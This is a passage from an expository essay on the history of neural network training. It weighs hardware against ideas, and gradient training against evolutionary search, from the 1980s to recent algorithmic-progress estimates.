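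Hardware cannot explain the whole delay either. Papert wrote that the demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, something else caused the first fifteen years of the delay.

Hooker's argument is strongest for the period after deep learning won, when chip-makers began to design processors around deep learning's calculations and alternatives became harder to try. Capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about models that generate text by diffusion, now that chips suit the transformer, but *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) stresses that researchers can also influence what chip-makers build. Today's gap between deep learning and its rivals partly reflects years of investment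 in the winner, so it is a poor measure of the gap in 2012.

### Whether other hardware would have favoured evolution

Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. However, evolutionary search scores a candidate network by running it forward, which involves the same multiplications as gradient training. Graphics processors therefore speed up both methods, so this advantage cannot explain why gradient training won.

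In evolved programs like Koza's, each candidate follows its own sequence of instructions, which suits ordinary processors but wastes most of a graphics chip's capacity. Ordinary processors dominated computing from the 1970s until the 2000s, and in 1999 Koza was using a thousand linked personal computers. Evolved programs therefore had suitable hardware for decades and still did not become a general route to machine intelligence.

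The most favourable hardware for evolution would have been a chip that ran networks forward very fast but could not run them backward, such as the analog and optical chips that Le Cun, Galland and Hinton considered in 1988. The earlier comparison of random perturbations with gradients implies that such a chip must be about 400 times as fast as one that can do both if the effective dimension of the loss is 1,000, and about 400,000 times as fast if it is a million. Intel sold an analog chip with about 10,000 weights in 1989, and a large enough speed advantage was conceivable for networks of that size. As networks grew, the advantage would have had to grow too, unless the effective dimension stayed small. The hardware lottery therefore explains why networks overtook hand-written rules better than it explains why gradients beat evolution.

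### Tools and methods that improved together

In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) argue that it is a mistake to explain deep learning's success by the properties of any single algorithm. They describe the whole field as an evolving population. Researchers publish variations on earlier designs, other researchers reuse parts of them, and designs that do badly on shared tests disappear.

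Their main idea comes from developmental biology. An animal's blood vessels grow towards tissue that needs oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle doesn't require a second mutation to supply it with blood. Kaznatcheev and Kording call such arrangements "deconstraints", because they let one part change without breaking the rest. Backpropagation plays this role in neural networks. When a researcher adds a layer, training adjusts all the weights to suit it, whereas a new rule in a hand-written program may break many old ones. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of whatever program a researcher writes, so researchers no longer have to derive new formulas for each design. Other tools now choose settings such as the step size.

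This helps to explain why progress became so fast once it began. It also makes the outcome look less like a single piece of luck, since each tool made the next improvement easier to find. Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that their account is qualitative, and it doesn't compare deep learning with evolutionary algorithms. Those algorithms adapt to a changed design just as automatically and never needed derivatives, which was a real convenience in the 1980s. Automatic differentiation removed most of that advantage, so software helped deep learning relative to evolutionary search in a way that graphics chips did not.

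### How the controversy closed and reopened

In a study of how researchers came to reject neural networks and later accept them, the sociologist Olazaran found that by 1969 hardly anyone was in a position to answer Minsky and Papert. Bernard Widrow, who had built some of the early networks, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics when its funding for networks ended in 1966. Rosenblatt still believed in his approach, but he depended on the Office of Naval Research, which could offer grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

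Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's results did not logically require people to abandon multilayer networks, and that money, institutions and the digital computer determined the outcome. His evidence for this is good, but it doesn't follow that more money would have produced deep learning in the 1970s. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the day.

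Olazaran also makes a stronger claim, that one side's technical superiority is the result of a controversy and cannot be its cause. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) similarly explains the later turn to neural networks by a controversy in which researchers redefined their machines, rather than by the validity of one model over another. The paper's opening scene fits this explanation badly. In it, a computer vision researcher recalls that Hinton's team had an error rate of 17% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, while the best rival entries had 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%. The experts in the room objected that the approach could not work, but they could not refute the result.

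Cardon and colleagues are more persuasive about the choice of test. The contest scored entries only on correct predictions. Many vision researchers also wanted to understand why each part of a system was there, and a network with tens of millions of unexplained parameters was a step backwards for them. If researchers had insisted on explanations, the field might have resisted deep learning for longer, though companies that wanted to sort photographs would have had little reason to wait.

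### The repeated invention of backpropagation

Several people invented backpropagation, or something very close to it, which suggests that the method didn't depend on luck.

| Who | When | What they wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineers, including Arthur Bryson | 1960s | Finding the best way to steer a system |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | Tracing rounding errors in calculations |
| Paul Werbos | early 1970s | Neural networks, then political forecasting |
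| David Parker and Yann LeCun, separately | by 1985 | Neural networks |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 1986 | Neural networks |

Werbos's experience shows that an invention could achieve little by itself. He told Olazaran that he took his method for training multilayer networks to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and explained that it overcame the limits described in *Perceptrons*. Minsky was not interested. He later told Olazaran that he remembered the idea, and that it had seemed too slow and likely to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard thought that training a multilayer network was not enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to a model of nationalism instead.

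The inventions of backpropagation may not all have been independent. Werbos believes that his idea spread by word of mouth. In 1981 he proposed a project on it to Charles Smith, who later helped fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos before publishing. Even if Werbos was right, Linnainmaa and the control engineers had developed the method independently. Backpropagation is an efficient use of the chain rule from elementary calculus, and people who need many slopes at once are likely to find it.

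Several researchers discovered backpropagation independently, which is strong evidence that somebody would almost certainly have found it. It is weaker evidence that backpropagation would win, because evolutionary search also had several separate origins. Fogel in California, Rechenberg in Berlin and Holland in Michigan all began work on it in the 1960s, largely without knowing of one another. Researchers were therefore almost certain to have both methods to choose from, and backpropagation needed far less computation to train a large network.

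## Whether computing power or new ideas had been missing

Backpropagation was widely known by 1986, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. If slow computers were the main obstacle during those 26 years, someone who extrapolated the price of computing, as Moravec did, could have forecast roughly when large networks would succeed. If the field was mainly missing ideas, nobody could have predicted the date from trends in computing power. Yudkowsky thinks ideas were missing, while Shulman gives most of the credit to hardware.

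### Yudkowsky's back-test

Cotra's forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky applies this rule to the past. It implies three or four halvings between 2006 and 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The methods of 2006 should therefore have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. By the same rule, the language-model designs that preceded the transformer should have matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, with about twice its computation. Yudkowsky believes neither result and concludes that the rule does not fit the history of the field.

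Nobody has run the Go experiment, but there is some evidence of how it would turn out. In 2006 the best Go programs had just adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs of this type, had nine more years of refinement before DeepMind tested it against AlphaGo. The version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine was still rated about 960 points higher on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost. If every doubling of computing power added 100 points, sixteen times the computing power would add only 400.

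Neural networks for Go were also closer to success than Yudkowsky's test suggests. In 2008 Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained small convolutional networks to predict expert players' moves. Their best single network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and predicted 34% of the moves. AlphaGo's network, with about four million parameters, predicted 57%. Size could account for much of that difference, but AlphaGo's network also had 13 layers, and in 2006 few people knew how to train a network that deep.

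Cotra's own text contains a partial answer to the back-test. As Alexander quotes it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that turn a task from practically impossible into "broadly feasible". The halving rule covers only the steady improvements. If deep learning was a breakthrough in this sense, the rule was never meant to be extrapolated back past it. That defends the rule, but a forecaster in 2006 would still have needed to predict the breakthrough separately.

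### Why deep networks were hard to train

Backpropagation carries the error backwards through the network, one layer at a time. In the simplest case, with one unit per layer, each layer multiplies the error signal by the unit's weight and by the slope of the function that the unit applies to its total. Most networks of the 1980s used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. With weights of 1, the signal shrinks at least to

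(1/4)³ = 1/64 after three layers

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000,000 after ten layers

The layers nearest the input then hardly learn. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. With weights of 8 and slopes of 1/4, the signal doubles at every layer and grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed these vanishing and exploding gradients in his 1991 diploma thesis.

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues found a way around the problem by training one layer at a time. The first layer learns, without labels, to represent the data well enough to reconstruct it. Its outputs become the data for the second layer, and so on. Once every layer has sensible weights, ordinary backpropagation adjusts the whole network. One network trained this way misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine that also had no built-in knowledge of images.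 Yudkowsky treats this work as the start of the deep-learning revolution.

A much simpler remedy was to choose better starting weights. In a layer with *n* inputs, many programmers drew each weight at random from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3*n*). When units work in the steep part of their curve, where the slope is about 1, a layer multiplies the size of the error signal by

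√(*n* × 1/(3*n*)) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

A third of the signal is left after two layers, which is tolerable, but only 1/243 after ten. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio recommended a range for the initial weights that, for layers of equal width, is √3 times as wide, which keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer. LeCun and others had published nearly the same advice in 1998.

The third remedy was the rectified unit, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 whenever it is active, however large the total. Nair and Hinton popularised these units in 2010, although Kunihiko Fukushima had used similar ones in 1969.

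Researchers could have written down all of these ideas without a 2010 computer, which supports Yudkowsky. But the calculation also explains why a shortage of computing power made researchers slow to value some ideas they already had. Choosing the starting weights badly does little harm in a two-layer network, and researchers could see the full benefit of choosing them well only if they had enough computing power to train ten layers.

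### Deep networks that worked before 2012

LeCun's group had trained convolutional networks with several layers since 1989, so Yudkowsky overstates the problem when he writes that around 2006 "deeper neural networks simply didn't work". Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the units that detect a given feature share the same weights, which leaves far fewer weights to learn. By the late 1990s banks were using these networks to read cheques.

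Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland provided a stronger counterexample in 2010. They trained ordinary, fully connected networks by plain backpropagation on a graphics card, without convolution, layer-by-layer pretraining or rectified units. They slightly distorted the training digits before every pass so that no two passes used quite the same images, a technique Simard's group had used in 2003. The largest network misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, the lowest error rate published at that time. Training took about 114 hours. The graphics card ran the network about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed roughly half a year.

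| Network | Layers | Weights | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | 4 | 9,760 | digits from envelopes | 5.0% |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 7 | 60,000 | standard digits | 0.8% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, largest, 2010 | 6 | 12 million | standard digits | 0.35% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, deepest, 2010 | 10 | 9 million | standard digits | 0.44% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 8 | 60 million | ImageNet photographs | 15.3% |

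The ten-layer network is the one that should have failed if Yudkowsky's account were right. It had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and Cireşan and colleagues drew its starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05, close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of that width. Cireşan and colleagues either chose the range well or were lucky, and with a much narrower one the network might not have learned.

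Adding layers did eventually make networks worse. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer convolutional network fitted even its training images worse than a 20-layer one. They fixed this by adding shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers unchanged, and then trained networks with 152 layers. So something like Yudkowsky's claim is true at greater depths, where faster computers alone were not enough. But the network that set a record in 2010 needed only ten layers, and AlexNet needed only eight.

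### What AlexNet added

Hinton later said that four things had been wrong with backpropagation in the 1980s. Two were shortages of resources, as the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. The other two were shortages of ideas, as researchers had started with badly chosen weights and used the wrong type of unit.

Training AlexNet took about seven million times as many operations as training LeCun's 1989 network. The 1989 network had about 65,000 connections, and each needed roughly six operations per training image, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Training it with 23 passes through 7,291 images therefore took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. AlexNet needs about 1.4 × 10⁹ operations to process one photograph and three times as many to learn from it, so 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs took about 4.6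 × 10¹⁷. LeCun's workstation trained the smaller network in three days. At the same speed, it would have taken about 58,000 years to train AlexNet.

A forecaster could have predicted much of that increase. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, as people often assumed, they would be about 41,000 times as fast after 23 years. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, and if each was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, the factor rises to 3.3 million. AlexNet also trained for five or six days instead of three, which roughly accounts for the rest. Without graphics cards, computers on the same trend would have been fast enough about nine years later. So someone in 1989 could have predicted from hardware trends that an experiment of this size would become feasible in the 2010s or early 2020s, but not whether it would work.

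AlexNet combined many old ideas with some recent ones. Convolution and backpropagation dated from the 1980s. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not use layer-by-layer pretraining, the idea that had restarted the field in 2006, though they wrote that they expected it to help. Pretraining was therefore unnecessary by 2012.

Rectified units mattered more. In a smaller test, a network that used them reached a given error six times as fast as one that used tanh, an older S-shaped unit. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, was new, and the network badly overfitted without it. Other refinements contributed little. One that balanced the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points, while the winning entry, an average of seven networks, beat the runner-up by almost eleven points.

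It is hard to know how well AlexNet would have done without the recent ideas. Dmytro Mishkin and colleagues later trained a reduced version, which named 40% of photographs correctly at the first guess with tanh units and 47% with rectified units. That is a substantial loss, but the network with tanh units, the older kind, still learned. AlexNet could not have been as large without the hardware, and the ideas seem to have turned a promising result into an overwhelming one.

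### LeCun's network on a laptop

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to see how much 33 years of progress would improve it. The original images were no longer available, so he shrank images from a later collection of digits to the same size. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. The network misread 4.1% of the test digits, close to the 5% it misread in 1989, so faster hardware alone had shortened training without much improving accuracy.

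Karpathy then kept the network the same size and used newer methods, including rectified units, dropout, a better version of gradient descent, a different loss and slightly shifted copies of the training images. The error fell to 1.6%. He had also increased the number of training passes from 23 to 80, which would have taken about ten days on LeCun's workstation, so LeCun's group could have done this in 1989 if they had known what to try.

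Progress still depended on data and computation as well as on the newer methods. Training the old design on about seven times as many images reduced its error to around 3%, and adding the newer methods reduced it to about 1.25%. Karpathy expected further gains to require a bigger network, and therefore more computation.

Karpathy's experiment and Cireşan's appear to support opposite conclusions. Karpathy held the size of the network fixed, so most of the improvement had to come from new ideas, whereas Cireşan used old ideas and got the improvement from more computation. Either approach worked on digits, which are an easy task by modern standards. But a competitive network for photographs would not have fitted onto a 1989 workstation, even with the ideas known in 2012.

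### Shulman, Kosoy and Xu on hardware

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman argued that on any plausible breakdown hardware accounted for more of AI's progress than human labour did, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour applied to AI by only a few. More computation also helps indirectly, he argued, because researchers can run more experiments and because some algorithms become attractive only when computation is plentiful. He wrote that forecasters should also consider labour and time, but give computation the most weight.

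Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that algorithms can improve even if the number of researchers stays constant, because researchers add to a stock of knowledge every year. Shulman accepted that when two quantities rise together, one cannot tell from their history alone which contributed more. He pointed to better evidence, such as tests of old software on new machines and the effects of sudden changes in hardware, like the arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips.

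Kosoy then asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic method of searching a game tree, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation. She also asked whether support vector machines could match the best image classifiers, and whether a chatbot of any size could compete with GPT-3 if it worked like ELIZA, a 1960s program that rearranged the user's words by fixed rules. She evidently thought the answer was no in each case. If old methods cannot reach modern performance with any reasonable amount of computation, it is misleading to say that new methods save a fixed percentage of it.

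Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested a model that could accommodate both positions. In his model, every algorithm has a range in which extra computation improves its performance, and above that range the returns diminish steeply. A new algorithm performs only slightly better than the old one within the old one's range, but its main advantage is that its own range is wider, so performance can keep rising as computation grows. The long-run trend therefore follows hardware, but only because researchers keep finding new algorithms as the old ones reach the top of their range.

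Kosoy pointed out that the model holds only if algorithmic innovation is so fast that it is rarely the bottleneck. She also asked why the relation between computation and performance should stay smooth when one algorithm replaces a completely different one. Xu answered that the exchange rate between computation in one year and computation in another had been fairly predictable. But if the older method's performance has levelled off, there is no exchange rate, because no feasible amount of computation would let it catch up.

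The history of neural networks gives Xu's model some support. Rectified units and dropout became popular within a few years of researchers beginning to train large networks on graphics cards. The model fits the previous two decades less well. Hochreiter had described vanishing gradients in 1991, and LeCun and others had published good advice on starting weights in 1998, but most of the field made little use of either. A forecaster who expected ideas to arrive once the hardware could support them would eventually have been right, but could not have estimated how long the delay would last.

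### Old and new chess engines

People can measure the contributions of hardware and software to chess separately because old engines still run. Another comment under the dialogue describes tests that Christiano commissioned from Michael Hippke. The tests compare Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Stockfish 8 was better than later versions for measuring computation during play, excluding development, because the later versions include neural networks.

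A competitor with the newer algorithms could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Running the old algorithms on newer hardware, the competitor could have won with far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By this measure, hardware had improved several times more than software on a logarithmic scale, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

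The answer reverses if the goal is to match 2015 performance. Fritz's algorithms gain less and less from more computation and cannot realistically reach that level, so software appears far more important. Xu's model predicts this pattern. Both measurements are correct, but each depends on the standard of play to be matched.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, offered a rough formula for the reversal. Suppose an engine's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its computation, and also rises steadily as programmers improve the software. If computation grows exponentially with time *t*, its logarithm grows in proportion to *t*, so, ignoring constants,

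rating ≈ log *t* + *t*

The rating then rises at a rate of 1/*t* + 1. The 1/*t* term comes from hardware and is large at first but shrinks over time, while the 1 comes from software and stays constant.

Shulman objected that new algorithms also do badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software work adapts programs to larger machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats older engines given equal resources, except on old machines with too little memory to load it. Better chess software was therefore useful at almost any scale. Neural networks depended more on scale, as the starting weights example shows.

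### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training computation, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30% because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like ImageNet but not at transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual gain at about 200% a year, so her adjustment made an already low estimate less accurate.

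*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 older designs, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time. It attributed about a fifth of the algorithmic gains over nine years to the transformer. It put the total algorithmic gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but concluded that growing computation had probably contributed more than algorithms to recent progress overall.

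Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, and found that all the changes they tested had together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, a standard recurrent design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger. At the training budgets typical of 2017, it needed about 77 times as much.

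For Yudkowsky's back-test, this means that an LSTM would probably have needed at least dozens of times as much computation as GPT-2 to match it, not twice as much, because GPT-2 used more computation than a typical model of 2017. His doubt about a fixed exchange rate was justified, though the largest models in the experiment had only 29 million parameters and the figure for 2017 is an extrapolation. Few people have looked for better LSTM settings at large scale, and finding them might narrow the gap.

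Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together account for 88% of the algorithmic gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more as the amount of computation grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by today's standards, better algorithms might have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20 over a decade, less than the 32-fold increase in computing power that Moore's law would have supplied. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore result from using more computation.

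The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Mixture-of-experts models seem to improve by 63% a year as budgets grow when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts AI companies' own measurements only a little, because they probably compare each new method with one that is a few months old. The distortion is much larger in a comparison of 2006 with 2016.

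The most recent estimates of the pace are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many different tests on a common scale and estimates about a sixfold improvement a year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | assumption for future training | 1.3 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
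| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | leading models, 2020–2025 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability across many tests | about 6 times |

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal figures for the loss that the company's models reach in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which contains the figures, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that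 advanced the frontier. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

The same figures show that capability can change considerably after pretraining. Three successive Claude models from 2024 and 2025 had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on an index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A forecaster who knew exactly how pretraining loss falls with computation would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

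Kaplan nevertheless called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. Shulman had described the same indirect effect in 2021. The computation used in one training run can therefore be a poor predictor of a model's ability, even when the total available to researchers largely determines how fast they improve their algorithms.

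### What a forecast from hardware alone leaves out

Alexander reports that from 2020 to 2025 the computation used to train leading models grew about 3.6 times a year, while better algorithms made that computation about 3 times as effective each year. On a logarithmic scale, computation contributed 54% of the combined growth. If algorithmic gains were sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, computation's share would fall to 42%. It is therefore unclear which contributed more, but a forecast that omits algorithms misses roughly half of the growth.

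A forecast based only on hardware prices misses even more, because training computation also depends on how much companies spend and how long they run their machines. At the pace Moravec once extrapolated, a thousandfold every twenty years, falling prices alone would take 40 years to increase effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, a millionfold. If training computation grows 3.6 times a year, the same increase takes about 11 years, and including threefold yearly algorithmic progress reduces that to just under six.

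In recent years, then, a forecaster extrapolating from hardware prices would have expected advances much later than they came. Before 2012, the main risk was in assuming that somebody would find an algorithm that kept improving up to AlexNet's size. The strongest evidence that neural networks would do so came from experiments on small tasks such as reading digits.

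## Experiments that compare evolution with gradient training

Small experiments could also test which training method would work better on larger networks. Researchers have compared evolutionary search with gradient training since the late 1980s, and which one does better has depended mostly on the kind of task. Gradient training does best when a network learns from scratch and the gradient of its loss can be computed for every weight. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and only occasionally receives a reward, so gradient methods have to use noisy estimates of the gradient. Fine-tuning starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained, which may leave less for either method to improve. A search over programs or network designs usually has no gradient to use.

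### Montana and Davis, 1989

Montana and Davis reported the best-known early win for evolution. They trained a network on 236 examples to pick out interesting signals in underwater sound recordings. It had four inputs, hidden layers of seven and ten units, and one output, for a total of 126 weights and biases. The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 networks. Its mutations changed all the incoming weights of two units at a time, and its crossover copied each unit's incoming weights as a block from one parent, because a unit's output depends on the combination of those weights.

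One pass of backpropagation through the training data counted as two scorings of a network by the genetic algorithm, because backpropagation also has to work backwards through the network. So the genetic algorithm got 10,000 scorings and backpropagation got 5,000 passes. The genetic algorithm finished with the lower error.

Montana and Davis argued that genetic algorithms should not share backpropagation's trouble with larger problems, because crossover and mutation can move a network out of one local minimum and into a lower one. But they compared the methods on only one size of network, so their experiment gave no evidence about scale. They had also tried several kinds of mutation and crossover before the comparison, while backpropagation ran with a single step size. They compared errors on the 236 training examples, although they had about 1,200 in all, so a reader could not tell which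 network would do better on new sounds.

In another experiment, Montana and Davis ran the genetic algorithm for 500 iterations and then switched to gradient steps. The error fell rapidly and soon levelled off. They took this as a warning about local minima, but the rapid fall also suggested that gradient steps improved a network much faster than evolution did until the network reached a local minimum.

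### Kitano, 1990

Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, objected that other researchers could not replicate this result, partly because they had no access to the sonar data. He compared a genetic algorithm with quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, on tasks that anyone could repeat. In one task, exactly one of the network's inputs is on, and the network must pass the signal through a smaller middle layer and switch on the matching output. The table shows how much computation each method needed to reduce the error to a tenth of its maximum, counting each scoring of a network as half a pass of backpropagation.

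| Inputs, middle units, outputs | Adjustable numbers | Quickprop (passes) | Genetic algorithm (equivalent passes) | Error if every output stays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 8.8 | 67 | 50% |
| 4, 2, 4 | 26 | 9.6 | 1,900 | 25% |
| 8, 3, 8 | 67 | 9.7 | 1,400 | 12.5% |
| 10, 5, 10 | 125 | 2.4 | 575 | 10% |
| 16, 4, 16 | 164 | 7.2 | 975 | 6% |

The genetic algorithm needed about 8 times as much computation as quickprop on the smallest network and between 135 and 240 times as much on the others in the table. The ratio does not rise steadily with size, but this does not necessarily contradict Kitano's conclusion that evolution scaled badly, because the target became easier as the networks grew. A network that leaves every output off makes one mistake per pattern. With sixteen outputs, that is only 6% of the maximum error, so the largest network could reach the target without learning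 the task.

Kitano also tested a hybrid against a stricter target, which gives better evidence. The hybrid began with the genetic algorithm and finished with backpropagation. On exclusive-or, which needs only nine weights and biases, it took 100 to 131 passes, close to the 92 that the best version of quickprop took. On the network with four inputs, a population of 50 failed to get near enough to a solution for backpropagation to take over, even after 200 generations. A population of 200 succeeded, but it took 58 generations, equivalent to 5,800 passes. Quickprop also did better on a harder task, telling apart two interlocking spirals with a network of 138 weights.

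Kitano suggested that crossover helped so little because how useful one weight is in a network depends on the others, so the good parts of two networks may not work together. He compared exclusive-or with a toy problem in which every digit contributes to the score independently. On the toy problem, highly ranked parents produced a new best candidate about three times as often as on exclusive-or. He thought genetic algorithms were more promising for designing networks than for setting their weights.

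Hinton had argued that the number of random trials must grow with the number of variables. By 1990, this argument and Kitano's measurements together gave good reason to expect backpropagation to beat evolution at training large networks on a differentiable loss. But Kitano's largest network had 164 parameters, and he allowed that evolution might do better on problems with many local minima.

### The record up to 2005

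Most of the field considered the question open. Yao's long review, *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999), collected results that favoured each side. In one, a genetic algorithm finished three tests in 3 hours and 20 minutes, while a form of backpropagation took 23 hours and 40 minutes. In another, a genetic algorithm took about twice as long as backpropagation on exclusive-or but was about ten times as fast on parity with seven inputs. Parity is unusually hard for gradient descent, so although this result looked like evidence that evolution scaled better, it was a poor guide to tasks such as recognising speech or photographs.

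Yao noticed that the result often depended on which versions of the algorithms researchers compared. Some compared an improved evolutionary algorithm with plain backpropagation, and others compared a plain genetic algorithm with improved backpropagation. He concluded that there was "no clear winner" and that the best method depended on the problem. An outsider who read his leading review thirteen years before AlexNet would therefore not have learned that gradient training would win.

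Igel wrote in *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies* (2003) that gradient methods are usually considerably faster when a network has the right answer for every training example, but that evolution is competitive when feedback is rare or delayed. He trained networks to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart, with feedback only when an attempt failed. He used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which weights to change together. A network with 42 weights succeeded after 895 attempts on average, compared with 3,600 for the best earlier evolutionary method and about 307,000 for a simple genetic algorithm from 1991.

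CMA-ES was so efficient because it kept a number for every pair of weights, but this also limited the size of the networks it could train. Igel's network required about 900 of these numbers, and a network with a million weights would require 500 billion.

In 2005, Cantú-Paz and Kamath corrected several faults of earlier experiments in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinations of Evolutionary Algorithms and Neural Networks*. They complained that most researchers tested a new combination on only a few data sets and often measured its error on the training examples. They used 15 data sets and measured accuracy on examples the networks had not seen.

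| Training method | Mean accuracy | Mean processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 83.4% | 10 seconds |
| Simple genetic algorithm, weights as strings of 0s and 1s | 85.4% | 277 seconds |
| More advanced evolutionary algorithm, weights as real numbers | 77.5% | 12 seconds |

The genetic algorithm was significantly more accurate than backpropagation on three of the data sets, and the differences on the other twelve could have been due to chance. The genetic algorithm took 27 times as long on average. Combining the two methods did not help much. When Cantú-Paz and Kamath refined every network in the population with five passes of backpropagation, the mean time rose to 131,000 seconds and the mean accuracy fell to 81.3%.

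Evolution could therefore match the accuracy of gradient training on small problems if computation hardly mattered. A reader who expected networks to grow a thousandfold would have paid more attention to the last column than to accuracy.

### Games and simulated robots in 2017

Evolution returned to prominence through reinforcement learning, where gradient methods usually vary the program's actions at random and then use backpropagation to make the successful actions more likely. If a game lasts for thousands of moves and ends with a single score, it is hard to tell which moves contributed to it. An evolution strategy instead changes the weights once, plays a whole game and records the score, so a longer game does not by itself make the estimate noisier.

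Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested an evolution strategy on Atari games and simulated robots. Each computer had the random seeds that the others used to generate their changes to the network, so it could reconstruct those changes, and the computers had to exchange only scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. After an hour of training on 720 cores, the method scored higher than the published results of A3C, a leading gradient method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on 28. It needed three to ten times as much play as A3C, but it avoided backpropagation and finished much sooner.

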